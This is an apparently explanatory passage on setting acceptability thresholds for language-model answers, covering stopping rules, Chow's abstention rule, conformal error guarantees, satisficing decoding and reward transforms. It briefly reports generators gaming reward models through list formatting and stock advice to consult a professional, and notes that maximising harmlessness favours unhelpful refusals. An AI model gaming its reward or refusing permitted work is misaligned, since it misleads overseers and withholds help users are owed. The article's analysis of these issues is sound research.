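An answer at or above the benchmark counts as certain to satisfy the user, and an answer 1 unit below it is assigned a 54 percent chance of doing so. Adding a constant to every score on a prompt shifts $v$ and $\kappa$ by the same amount, so the arbitrary offset of a Bradley-Terry model does not affect these probabilities.

The trouble is that medians also vary because the generator really does write better answers to some prompts than to others, and the percentile removes that difference too. Suppose the answers to the two example prompts have average qualities of −3 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores are perfect. The benchmarks are then −0.67 and 4.33:

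| Answer | Distance from threshold | Judges who would accept it | Acceptance rate by the percentile method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, link to the policy | −3 | 5% | 18% |
| Headphones, 30-day limit | −1 | 27% | 84% |
| Order number, short answer | +1 | 73% | 7% |
| Order number, longer answer | +3 | 95% | 42% |

The unacceptable answer about the 30-day limit gets twice the rate of the longer answer about the order number, even though nearly every judge would accept the longer one. One answer in a hundred reaches the benchmark by definition, however bad the others are, so the method will eventually return an answer to any prompt.

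In practice, nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance. The algorithm therefore generates a minimum number of answers, estimates the upper tail from the scores above the median, and uses a high estimate of the stopping level so that it doesn't stop too soon. It repeats the calculation after each new answer. For rewards that follow an exponential distribution, Kalayci and colleagues proved that learning the distribution this way loses at most roughly the average reward of one answer, ignoring logarithmic factors. That bound is loose, since generating one answer and stopping would yield that much on average.

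Kalayci and colleagues got more encouraging results in experiments with 200 prompts, four generators and two reward models, using 960 answers for each combination. Users who can't easily put a price on an answer can set a target acceptance rate instead. For targets of 75 percent or more, the method needed 15 to 35 percent fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same rate. With equal average budgets, its chosen answer beat the best-of-N answer more than 54 percent of the time at most prices, counting ties as half. However, the acceptance rates came from the formula above, not from people, so the results show a saving in computation at a given rank among the generator's own answers, but not how many of the answers were good enough.

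### The price of a bad answer

A developer who knows what mistakes cost can calculate the threshold directly. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applies a classical rule from work that C. K. Chow published in 1970 on when a recognition system should decline to decide. Suppose a good answer gains the shop 1, abstaining gains 0, and a bad answer loses $k$. If an answer is good with probability $p$, sending it gains on average

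$$p-k(1-p),$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

For a calibrated anchored reward $R$, the odds of acceptance are $e^{R}$ to 1. The condition on $p$ requires odds better than $k$ to 1, which gives

$$R>\ln k.$$

With these payoffs, zero is the right threshold only when a bad answer loses the shop as much as a good one gains. If a bad answer loses four times what a good one gains, the shop should send an answer only when its chance of being good is above 80 percent, which means a reward above 1.39. The short answer about the order number has a reward of 1 and would lose the shop 0.34 on average, while the longer one has a reward of 3 and would gain 0.76. If a bad answer loses only half what a good one gains, the threshold falls to −0.69, and the shop should send some answers that most judges would reject.

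Abstaining is rarely free. If passing a request to an employee costs 0.5, the required probability becomes

$$\frac{k-0.5}{k+1},$$

or 70 percent for $k=4$, and the threshold drops to a reward of 0.85. The same arithmetic gives a verdict on Rho and Lee's guardrail. It lost 3.3 good answers for each bad one it avoided, so if abstaining is free, it was worth using only if a bad answer cost more than 3.3 times what a good one gained.

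The probability in Chow's rule must be accurate for the answer the system selects. Best-of-N sampling favours overrated answers, so putting the winner's score straight into the formula gives too high a probability. In the earlier calculation with 64 answers about the headphones, the winner's average score of +0.3 implies an acceptance rate of 57 percent, but its average true quality of −1.3 implies about 21 percent. A developer therefore has to calibrate the rewards of winning answers separately, with the same number of samples as in live use.

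Penalizing errors also changes which model ranks highest. Ravikumar rescored the published results of eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with a penalty for errors. GPT-4o had answered 38.2 percent of the questions correctly and 60.8 percent wrongly, which put it second on accuracy. With $k=1$ it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A system that never answered would have beaten all eight, because even the most accurate model was right on only 47 percent of the questions it attempted. Ordinary accuracy scoring gave these models no incentive to abstain, because it gives zero for both errors and abstentions. This corresponds to $k=0$, where a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

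### Giving up partway through an answer

Chow's rule can also apply before an answer is finished. In *Knowing When to Quit*, the system gives up when the expected reward of continuing falls to the reward for abstaining. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward of continuing is the probability of eventually being correct. A reward of 0.8 for abstaining corresponds to $k=4$ in the shop's terms.

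To estimate this probability, the researchers had each language model solve many problems and recorded whether its final answers were correct. They then trained a small two-layer network, called a probe, to predict whether the final answer would be correct from the model's internal activations after every token (a word or part of a word). The probe adds very little computation because the model produces these activations anyway.

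They proved that, with perfect estimates, the rule earns at least as much on average as never abstaining, and at least as much as deciding from the prompt alone. But it can earn less than a rule that waits. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5 and the chance of success has dropped to 0.4. After the next step of reasoning, the chance will be 0.9 with probability 0.4, and otherwise about 0.07. Giving up now earns 0.5, while waiting one step and then deciding earns $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.5=0.66$ on average. The researchers call this difference the option value of waiting. Their reward doesn't account for computation, so giving up early is better only if the tokens it saves are worth more than the lost chance of a recovery.

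They tested the rule with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, two small language models, on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The baselines decided from the prompt alone or after a fixed number of tokens. On OlympiadBench, Phi-3 gets 16 percent of problems right. When it answered only one problem in ten under the rule, it got 64 percent right, compared with 34 percent for the best baseline. Qwen's accuracy rose from 43 to 91 percent, compared with 75 percent for the best baseline. With $k=4$, Qwen's remaining answers would have been worth sending on average, but Phi-3's would not.

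Watching the answer develop saves fewer tokens than deciding from the prompt alone, because the system generates some text before it abstains. It kept 63 to 86 percent of the prompt-only savings when the system abstained on 10 percent of problems, and 92 to 95 percent when it abstained on 90 percent. The probe also worked on the problem set it had not trained on, which suggests that it picks up general signs of trouble. However, mathematics has a definite final answer to predict. In a test on avoiding toxic text, all of Qwen's remaining responses were non-toxic once it abstained on 30 percent of prompts, while the best baseline had to abstain on 60 percent to reach the same result. Neither experiment used human verdicts on whether an answer was good enough for its prompt.

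### Telling the model how sure it must be

Developers can also state the required confidence in the prompt and train the model to abstain when its confidence is lower. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with training a separate selector to decide which of an unchanged model's answers to release. For a confidence threshold $t$, they scored a correct answer as $1-t$, an error as $-t$ and an abstention as 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above $t$, as in Chow's rule with $k=t/(1-t)$.

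All the systems started from Qwen3-14B. For the first approach, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which has a model try several responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They tested four versions with three runs each. For the second approach, they trained the selector to predict which of the original model's answers were correct, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They fitted its probabilities on another 500 questions and tested all the systems at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, which the reinforcement learning had not used.

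The selector did better than a simpler filter that asked the original model whether its own answer was true and calibrated the reply. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector released answers to 30.9 percent of 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2 percent for the filter, and the share of released answers that were wrong was 14.5 percent rather than 23.0 percent. Most of the additional answers came at the stricter threshold, where the filter released only two answers. Giving the filter the selector's training labels didn't help, so the gain came from learning to read the question and answer together.

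The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. Making the penalty depend on the stated threshold raised the average score by 0.036, but the 99 percent interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084. Terven and colleagues point out one difficulty, which is that training compares each of the eight responses to a question with the others. If all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers their scores equally and the comparison doesn't change. The model gets a direct signal about the penalty for errors only when some of the eight are answers and the rest are abstentions.

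For a team that already has a reward model, the comparison favours leaving the generator unchanged and improving the decision about which answers to send. With three runs per version and a small training budget, it can't show that reinforcement learning is the wrong approach in general.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Chow's rule depends on calibrated probabilities. Conformal methods set a threshold from labelled examples instead, and guarantee an error rate even when the scores are poorly calibrated. They mainly assume exchangeability, meaning the new request could equally well have appeared anywhere among the labelled ones.

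Suppose the shop wants to send a bad answer on at most 5 percent of requests, and employees judge the answers the system would have sent to 99 past requests. Adding the new request makes 100, and 5 percent of 100 is 5, so the cut-off is the fifth-highest score among the bad answers. If their five highest scores are 2.4, 1.9, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8, the shop sends any new answer that scores above 0.8.

The rule works because the new request and the 99 old ones form a group of 100, and the new request is equally likely to be any of them. The shop sends a bad answer to the new request only if that answer is among the group's five highest-scoring bad answers. At most five of the 100 requests can have those answers, so the probability of sending a bad one is at most 5 percent. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies this rule to language models that solve problems. With 300 labelled problems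 and a limit of 6.5 percent, the rule lets at most 18 wrong answers pass during calibration, so the expected risk is at most 19/301, or 6.3 percent.

Each labelled example has to be the final answer to a request, after all sampling and selection. Sixteen answers to the same request are not sixteen independent examples.

#### A share of which answers?

The 5 percent in this example is a share of all requests, including those the shop leaves unanswered. If the system answers only 40 percent of requests, up to one in eight of its answers could be bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the error rate among accepted answers, which is usually closer to what a customer cares about, and looks for the threshold that accepts the most answers within that limit.

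Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit the bad share of the answers that a system selects from a batch. For each new answer, they count the bad labelled answers that score at least as high, add 1, and divide by the number of labelled answers plus 1. The result is a p-value, which is small when few bad answers do so well. They then sort the batch by p-value and compare the $i$-th smallest of $m$ with $\alpha i/m$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share. Here are the six highest-scoring answers from a batch of ten, with the same 99 labels and $\alpha=0.05$:

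| Score of the new answer | Bad labelled answers at least as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2.6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 1.7 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The method finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit and selects every answer down to that row. Here it selects four answers; the other four score below zero and fail. The previous cut-off of 0.8 would have released six. Averaged over many batches, at most 5 percent of the selected answers will be bad, although the share in any single batch can exceed that.

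As a result, whether a customer gets an answer can depend on what else is in the batch. This is tolerable for sorting a day's reports but awkward for live chat.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and on machine-written reports of chest X-rays, and the error rates stayed within their limits. At a 5 percent limit, it selected about half of the good TriviaQA answers from Llama 2 13B but almost none from the weaker OPT 13B. Releasing every answer to which the model assigned at least 95 percent confidence exceeded the limit. The method needed only a few hundred labelled examples, but its guarantee depends on how well the labels identify good answers. An X-ray report counted as good if at least 12 of its 14 findings matched those of a radiologist's report, so a report that missed a serious finding could still pass.

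*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead guarantees that, for a chosen share of prompts, at least one answer in a set is good enough. The system generates answers one at a time, drops those that look poor or nearly repeat an earlier one, and stops when its confidence that the remaining set contains a good answer passes a cut-off. The cut-offs for quality, similarity and confidence are calibrated together to meet the guarantee. This suits a radiologist who can pick from three draft reports. It is less useful to a customer who receives three answers about her headphones, one of which is probably right, because she still has to work out which one. When no setting meets the target, calibration fails and the developer learns that the generator isn't good enough for the task.

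#### How certain, and how much to withhold

The guarantees from the 99 labels and from the batch method hold on average over possible sets of labelled examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate. Learn Then Test, the framework that Quach and colleagues use, limits the chance of such a threshold but needs more data. According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, a developer who tests ten cut-offs and wants 90 percent certainty of at most 10 percent errors needs at least 44 accepted examples with no mistakes. If the true error rate were 10 percent, the probability of 44 correct answers in a row would be just under the 1 percent allowed for each of the ten tests.

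No calibration method can avoid withholding answers when the generator often fails. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum. Suppose a share $\mu$ of all answers is bad and the developer tolerates a share $\alpha$ among those sent. The most efficient system would withhold only bad answers, and even then it must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

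If a language model makes errors on 24 percent of a task, limiting errors to 10 percent of the answers it releases requires withholding at least 15.6 percent of its output. By the same formula, a score that perfectly separated good answers from bad ones could have matched the error rate of Rho and Lee's guardrail by withholding about 15 percent of answers, while the guardrail withheld 44 percent. If the scores contain no information about quality, only withholding everything can guarantee the limit. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in the reward model, and a better calibration method cannot make up for uninformative scores.

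Meeting an error limit also doesn't make every answer worth sending. Suppose 90 of a hundred answers each have a 99 percent chance of being good, and the other ten each have a 60 percent chance. The expected error rate is 4.9 percent, within a 5 percent limit, but with $k=4$, sending any of those ten loses 1 on average. A shop that knows its costs should apply Chow's rule to each answer and use the limit as a check on the overall error rate.

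### When the prompts or the standards change

Exchangeability fails when new requests differ from the labelled ones. Terven and colleagues tested this by applying the selector they had calibrated on TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. At the 65 percent threshold, fewer than 35 percent of the released answers should have been wrong, but 45.7 percent were. At the 85 percent threshold, fewer than 15 percent should have been wrong, but 33.8 percent were. The selector still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, but it would have scored higher by never answering.

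Some of these errors came from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. With the reviewed labels, the selector's score on NQ-Open moved close to zero but was still not clearly positive. Terven and colleagues used ordinary calibration without a formal guarantee, but the same kind of grading error would also affect a conformal threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee when the data shift.

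A developer can correct for a known change in the mix of prompts. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points to conformal methods that do this by weighting the labelled examples. If refund questions made up 20 percent of the labelled requests but 40 percent of the requests in December, each refund label would get a weight of 2 and every other label a weight of 0.75. This works only if answers to refund questions are as good in December as they were before. It also doesn't help with a kind of question that the labelled data don't contain.

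Weighting cannot correct for a change in the judges' standards, because the old labels reflect the old standards. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds, the size estimated earlier from the Arena votes, would raise a 5 percent error rate to about 8 percent if it affected every answer equally. The shop would see no sign of this in its prompts or scores. It should also collect new verdicts on a sample of the answers it withholds, since a threshold can become too strict as well as too lenient.

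## When does the difference between good and better still matter?

A cut-off separates the answers a shop should send from those it should withhold, but it doesn't distinguish between the answers above it. If the shop cares only about acceptance, the difference between two such answers matters less the further they are above the cut-off. On the order-number prompt, the two answers have rewards of 1 and 3, so judges would accept them 73 and 95 percent of the time, and sending the better one would satisfy 22 more customers in a hundred. Two answers with rewards of 5 and 7 are just as far apart, but sending the better one would satisfy only 0.6 more in a hundred.

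### A minimum for some qualities

The argument for settling for good enough is strongest when an answer's qualities conflict. For example, maximising harmlessness favours refusals, which are rarely helpful. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's satisficing to this problem with a method called SITAlign, which maximises one reward and requires the others only to reach a threshold. It does this during generation, without retraining the model.

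For each possible next token $z$, let $Q_i(z)$ be the average score on quality $i$ that the finished answer would get. SITAlign looks for the token probabilities $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_1(z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_i(z)]\ge b_i,\quad i=2,\dots,N.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the generator's original distribution, the KL term penalises moving away from it, and $b_i$ is the threshold for quality $i$. The solution is

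$$\pi(z)\propto \pi_0(z)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[Q_1(z)+\textstyle\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i Q_i(z)\big]\Big).$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ is zero when quality $i$ would exceed its threshold, so a quality that is already good enough stops influencing the next token. Finding the exact weights during generation would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them with a formula. It estimates each $Q_i$ by completing the answer from each of ten candidate tokens and scoring the results.

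To see whether a threshold made sense, the researchers generated answers to prompts from a safety dataset and scored them with a reward model, with scores ranging from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. For the main experiments, they chose thresholds of −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour, at which GPT-4 rated the new answers at least as good as a baseline model's half the time. That criterion is only relative, so an answer can match a dull baseline and still not be funny enough.

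Each threshold was the same for every prompt in a task, although the researchers note that acceptable levels can vary widely with the user and context. If the reward model's scores are too high on one prompt and too low on another, a threshold of −12 is lenient on the first and strict on the second. The threshold also applies only to the average over possible continuations. If one next token leads to answers that average −20 for harmlessness and another to answers that average −8, SITAlign could choose the first a third of the time and still meet a threshold of −12.

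The main comparison was with multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted combination of rewards. SITAlign had a higher rate of wins and ties for helpfulness, by 22.3 percent with a threshold on harmlessness and by about 10 percent with a threshold on humour. But multi-objective decoding did better on the qualities that SITAlign only required to meet a threshold, so part of SITAlign's gain came from accepting worse results on those qualities. A fairer test would reduce their weight in multi-objective decoding until both methods just met the same threshold. At any single token, SITAlign is itself a weighted combination, so its distinctive advantage is that it can change the weights as the answer develops.

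### What a pass-or-fail reward teaches

Thresholds cause more difficulty when developers use the reward to train the generator. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If every passing answer has a reward of 1 and every failing answer a reward of 0, training multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor. Even unlimited training would remove the failures but leave the passing answers in the same proportions. If the generator wrote the short and the longer answer about the order number equally often before training, it would still do so afterwards.

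In practice, the training signal can also run out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight answers in a group pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. The same happens if all eight fail. When each answer passes with probability $p$, the chance of one or the other is $p^8+(1-p)^8$, which is under 1 percent at $p=0.5$, 43 percent at $p=0.9$ and 92 percent at $p=0.99$. It is also 92 percent at $p=0.01$, so a pass-or-fail reward gives little guidance on hard prompts too.

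*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test for reward models, cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores for a single prompt both affect training. Scores that don't vary give no training signal, but that is a problem only if there is something left to learn. If a developer just wants 99 percent of answers to pass, and all eight answers in a prompt's group pass, the prompt usually needs no more work.

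Some evidence suggests that a better reward model doesn't always produce a better generator. Malik and colleagues trained one generator separately with each of nine reward models, whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. All nine came from the generator's model family and had been trained on similar prompts. Training raised the generator's average score on other benchmarks from 54.1 to between 59.5 and 60.7, with no clear advantage for the better reward models. But those benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is correct, so their scores would hardly reflect an improvement from a good answer to an excellent one.

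### Telling excellent answers from great ones

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning depends mainly on the reward model ranking the best answers correctly. In their theoretical model, an answer's true quality is its percentile among the original generator's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model's scores are also spread uniformly over that scale, but they may put answers in the wrong order.

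The formula above shows why ranking errors matter most among the top answers. With $\beta=0.1$, training shifts 63 percent of the probability to the top tenth of scores and leaves only 0.7 percent in the bottom half. A perfect reward model would raise the average answer to the 90th percentile. Reversing the order of the bottom half would lower that average only to the 89.8th percentile, while reversing the top half would lower it to about the 60th.

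This argument is about how much the generator can improve, not whether its answers are acceptable. If a reward model reversed the order of the top tenth of answers but ranked the rest correctly, even extreme training would leave the generator's answers near the 90th percentile, which could be good enough for an easy prompt. The mistake matters more as the generator improves, because answers that were once in the top tenth become ordinary and developers need to tell them apart.

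Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model checked each answer against them. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, so two strong answers could easily tie. To separate them, GPT-4.1 compared the answers and added or refined criteria. For these comparisons, the researchers used pairs of "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, pairs of "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a diverse set from several strong models.

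They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, with GRPO. The win rates show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubric's ranking of two answers matched GPT-4.1's, with one column for pairs from the stronger model and one for pairs from the weaker model.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger model's answers | Agreement, weaker model's answers |
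|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the cleanest test, because only the quality of the examples changes. The great pair gave higher win rates and better agreement on strong answers, but slightly lower agreement on weak ones. This supports the theory. The last two rows support it less clearly, because diverse pairs led to better training but slightly lower agreement on strong answers. Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so agreement below 50 percent doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing.

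GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers chose this setup so that a mismatch between two judges would not affect the comparison, but it means the win rates measure GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria came from medical experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. In longer training runs, performance with the initial rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly. Refining the rubrics with several diverse pairs delayed the decline.

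Comparing strong answers can also show that a threshold was too low. In one of their examples, two great answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met it. That criterion looks more like a requirement for any acceptable answer than a refinement.

### Rewards that level off

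A developer who can't rank the best answers reliably can instead give those differences less influence. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the reward $r$ with

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference answer that is good enough for the prompt. Far below the reference, $u$ rises almost as fast as $r$. Far above it, $u$ is nearly flat. It never becomes completely flat, so the better of two answers still gets the higher reward.

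Suppose the reference is at the acceptability threshold. Improving an answer to the headphones prompt from −3 to −1 raises $u$ by 1.74, while improving an answer to the order-number prompt from 1 to 3 raises $u$ by 0.26. The original reward rises by 2 in both cases. With $\beta=1$, training on the original reward would multiply the odds of the better answer relative to the worse one by 7.4 on each prompt. Training on $u$ would multiply them by 5.7 on the headphones prompt and 1.3 on the order-number prompt.

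The effect is more extreme for the highest-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers that would beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Training on the original reward increases the odds of the second answer relative to the first tenfold, while training on the transformed reward increases them by about 1 percent. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so the tenfold increase could largely reflect noise.

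#### Choosing the reference

An ordinary reward model needs a separate reference for each prompt because a score of zero has no fixed meaning. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, results were worse than with the original reward. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores as the reference.

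A percentile has the same weakness here as in the stopping rule of Kalayci and colleagues, because it depends on how good the generator's answers are. If answers to the headphones prompt average −3 with a standard deviation of 1, the 85th percentile is about −2. Improving an answer from −1 to 1 would then raise $u$ by only 0.27, even though the answer crosses the acceptability threshold. If the reference were the threshold itself, the same improvement would raise $u$ by 1.

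An anchored reward $R$ avoids this problem because its reference is zero on every prompt. The transformed reward is then $\log\sigma(R)$, the log probability that a judge would accept the answer. Wang and colleagues derive the same formula for reward models trained on good-or-bad labels for single answers. Neither they nor Rho and Lee trained a generator with an anchored reward in this way.

#### Effects on training

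Wang and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to both a larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2, the transformed reward gave better results at every distance from the original generator. It also led to fewer answers with very low or suspiciously high scores. The trained generators relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two tricks that raised the score. These experiments used no new human judgements, and one of the two judges was trained on the same preference data as the reward model.

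The transformation also helps to combine several qualities. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of being good enough on both helpfulness and harmlessness, taken separately, while another has a 45 percent chance on helpfulness and a 99 percent chance on harmlessness. Adding the original rewards gives both answers the same total. Adding the transformed rewards favours the first answer because, if the two judgements are independent, it has an 81 percent chance of passing on both qualities, compared with 45 percent for the second. Like SITAlign, this stops a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another, but it does so gradually instead of at a fixed threshold.

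The transformation has no effect on best-of-N sampling with a single reward, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. It can also lose much of its effect in GRPO. If three answers lie 5, 6 and 7 units above the reference, the transformed rewards differ by less than 0.01. But GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which restores the differences. The resulting advantages are about −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0, compared with −1.2, 0 and 1.2 for the original rewards. Wang and colleagues used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization, so their results don't show how well the transformation works with GRPO.

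### When several answers are equally right

For some questions, a reward model should not have strong preferences among the acceptable answers. RewardBench 2 includes 102 such prompts in a set called Ties. One is to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and endless wrong ones. A model's result on Ties combines two tests. The first is whether it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

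Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.6, "violet" 3.1 and "brown" 1.5. The three correct answers are within 0.9 of each other, and the lowest of them is 1.6 above "brown", so the model passes both tests. If "red" scored 6.0 instead, the model would pass the first test but fail the second. Best-of-N sampling would still return a correct answer. But training with $\beta=1$ would make "red" about seven times as likely relative to "green" as before, and the generator would lose variety without becoming more accurate.

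The reward model that ranked first overall in Malik and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 81.2 on Ties. The best Ties score was 90.6, from LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter model that ranked third overall. The lowest among the 21 leading models was 67.2. Training data made a large difference. For reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best Ties scores Malik and colleagues got were 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another, and 87.6 with both combined.

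Small models can do much worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores between 4.1 and 12.5 for reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained by four different methods. Other recent figures are harder to compare. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts because they don't fit a format with one correct answer. *VERA* (2026) has judges select answers without scoring them, and warns that its Ties results can't be compared with the published ones, which take score gaps into account. Developers can also ask a language-model judge directly to keep the scores of correct answers close together and save larger gaps for separating right from wrong, as the starting instructions in *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) do.

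A high Ties score does not show that a reward model has an acceptability threshold. Adding 10 to every score on the rainbow prompt doesn't change the result of either test. Ties also always includes correct answers, so it doesn't check whether a reward model would reject a set in which every answer is wrong.

### Choosing by task

A threshold is enough for requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't, such as giving the correct refund limit in the shop's answer. It also suits the low-stakes summaries for which Rho and Lee recommend their accelerator.

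Where extra quality increases acceptance, the shop may only need to raise its threshold. Suppose the quality of answers to the order-number prompt averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. Sending the first answer that scores above zero takes about one attempt, and customers accept it about 85 percent of the time. Sending the best of sixteen answers raises acceptance to 97 percent. Sending the first answer that scores above 3 achieves about the same rate with only 6.3 attempts on average.

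Ranking the answers above the threshold is useful when small improvements still matter. A daughter choosing a birthday poem wants the one that sounds most like her father, even if several are good enough to read aloud. A hospital may care about a detail that makes one sound medical answer more useful than another. Ranking also helps developers train a generator to write better answers than it usually does, provided the reward model can tell the best ones apart.

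One anchored reward can serve all these purposes. The shop can set a cutoff at zero or higher to decide whether to send an answer, and use the reward's ranking to choose among the answers that pass. It can train with $\log\sigma(R)$ when it trusts the threshold more than the ranking among the best answers. The network can learn both the threshold and the ranking from the same records. If two answers have rewards of 3 and 5, fewer than one judge in a hundred would reject both, so nearly every record is an ordinary comparison between good answers. On a hard prompt, most records are rejections, from which the network mainly learns where the threshold lies.

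The shop still has to test separately whether the reward model can recognize acceptable answers and whether it can rank them. Of the three measures that Rho and Lee recommend, precision and the false positive rate matter most for a guardrail. Recall matters most for an accelerator, because a reward model that misses acceptable answers makes the system keep searching. A reward model could do well on all three measures and still be unable to rank two acceptable answers, so testing its ranking requires pairs in which judges have accepted both answers.
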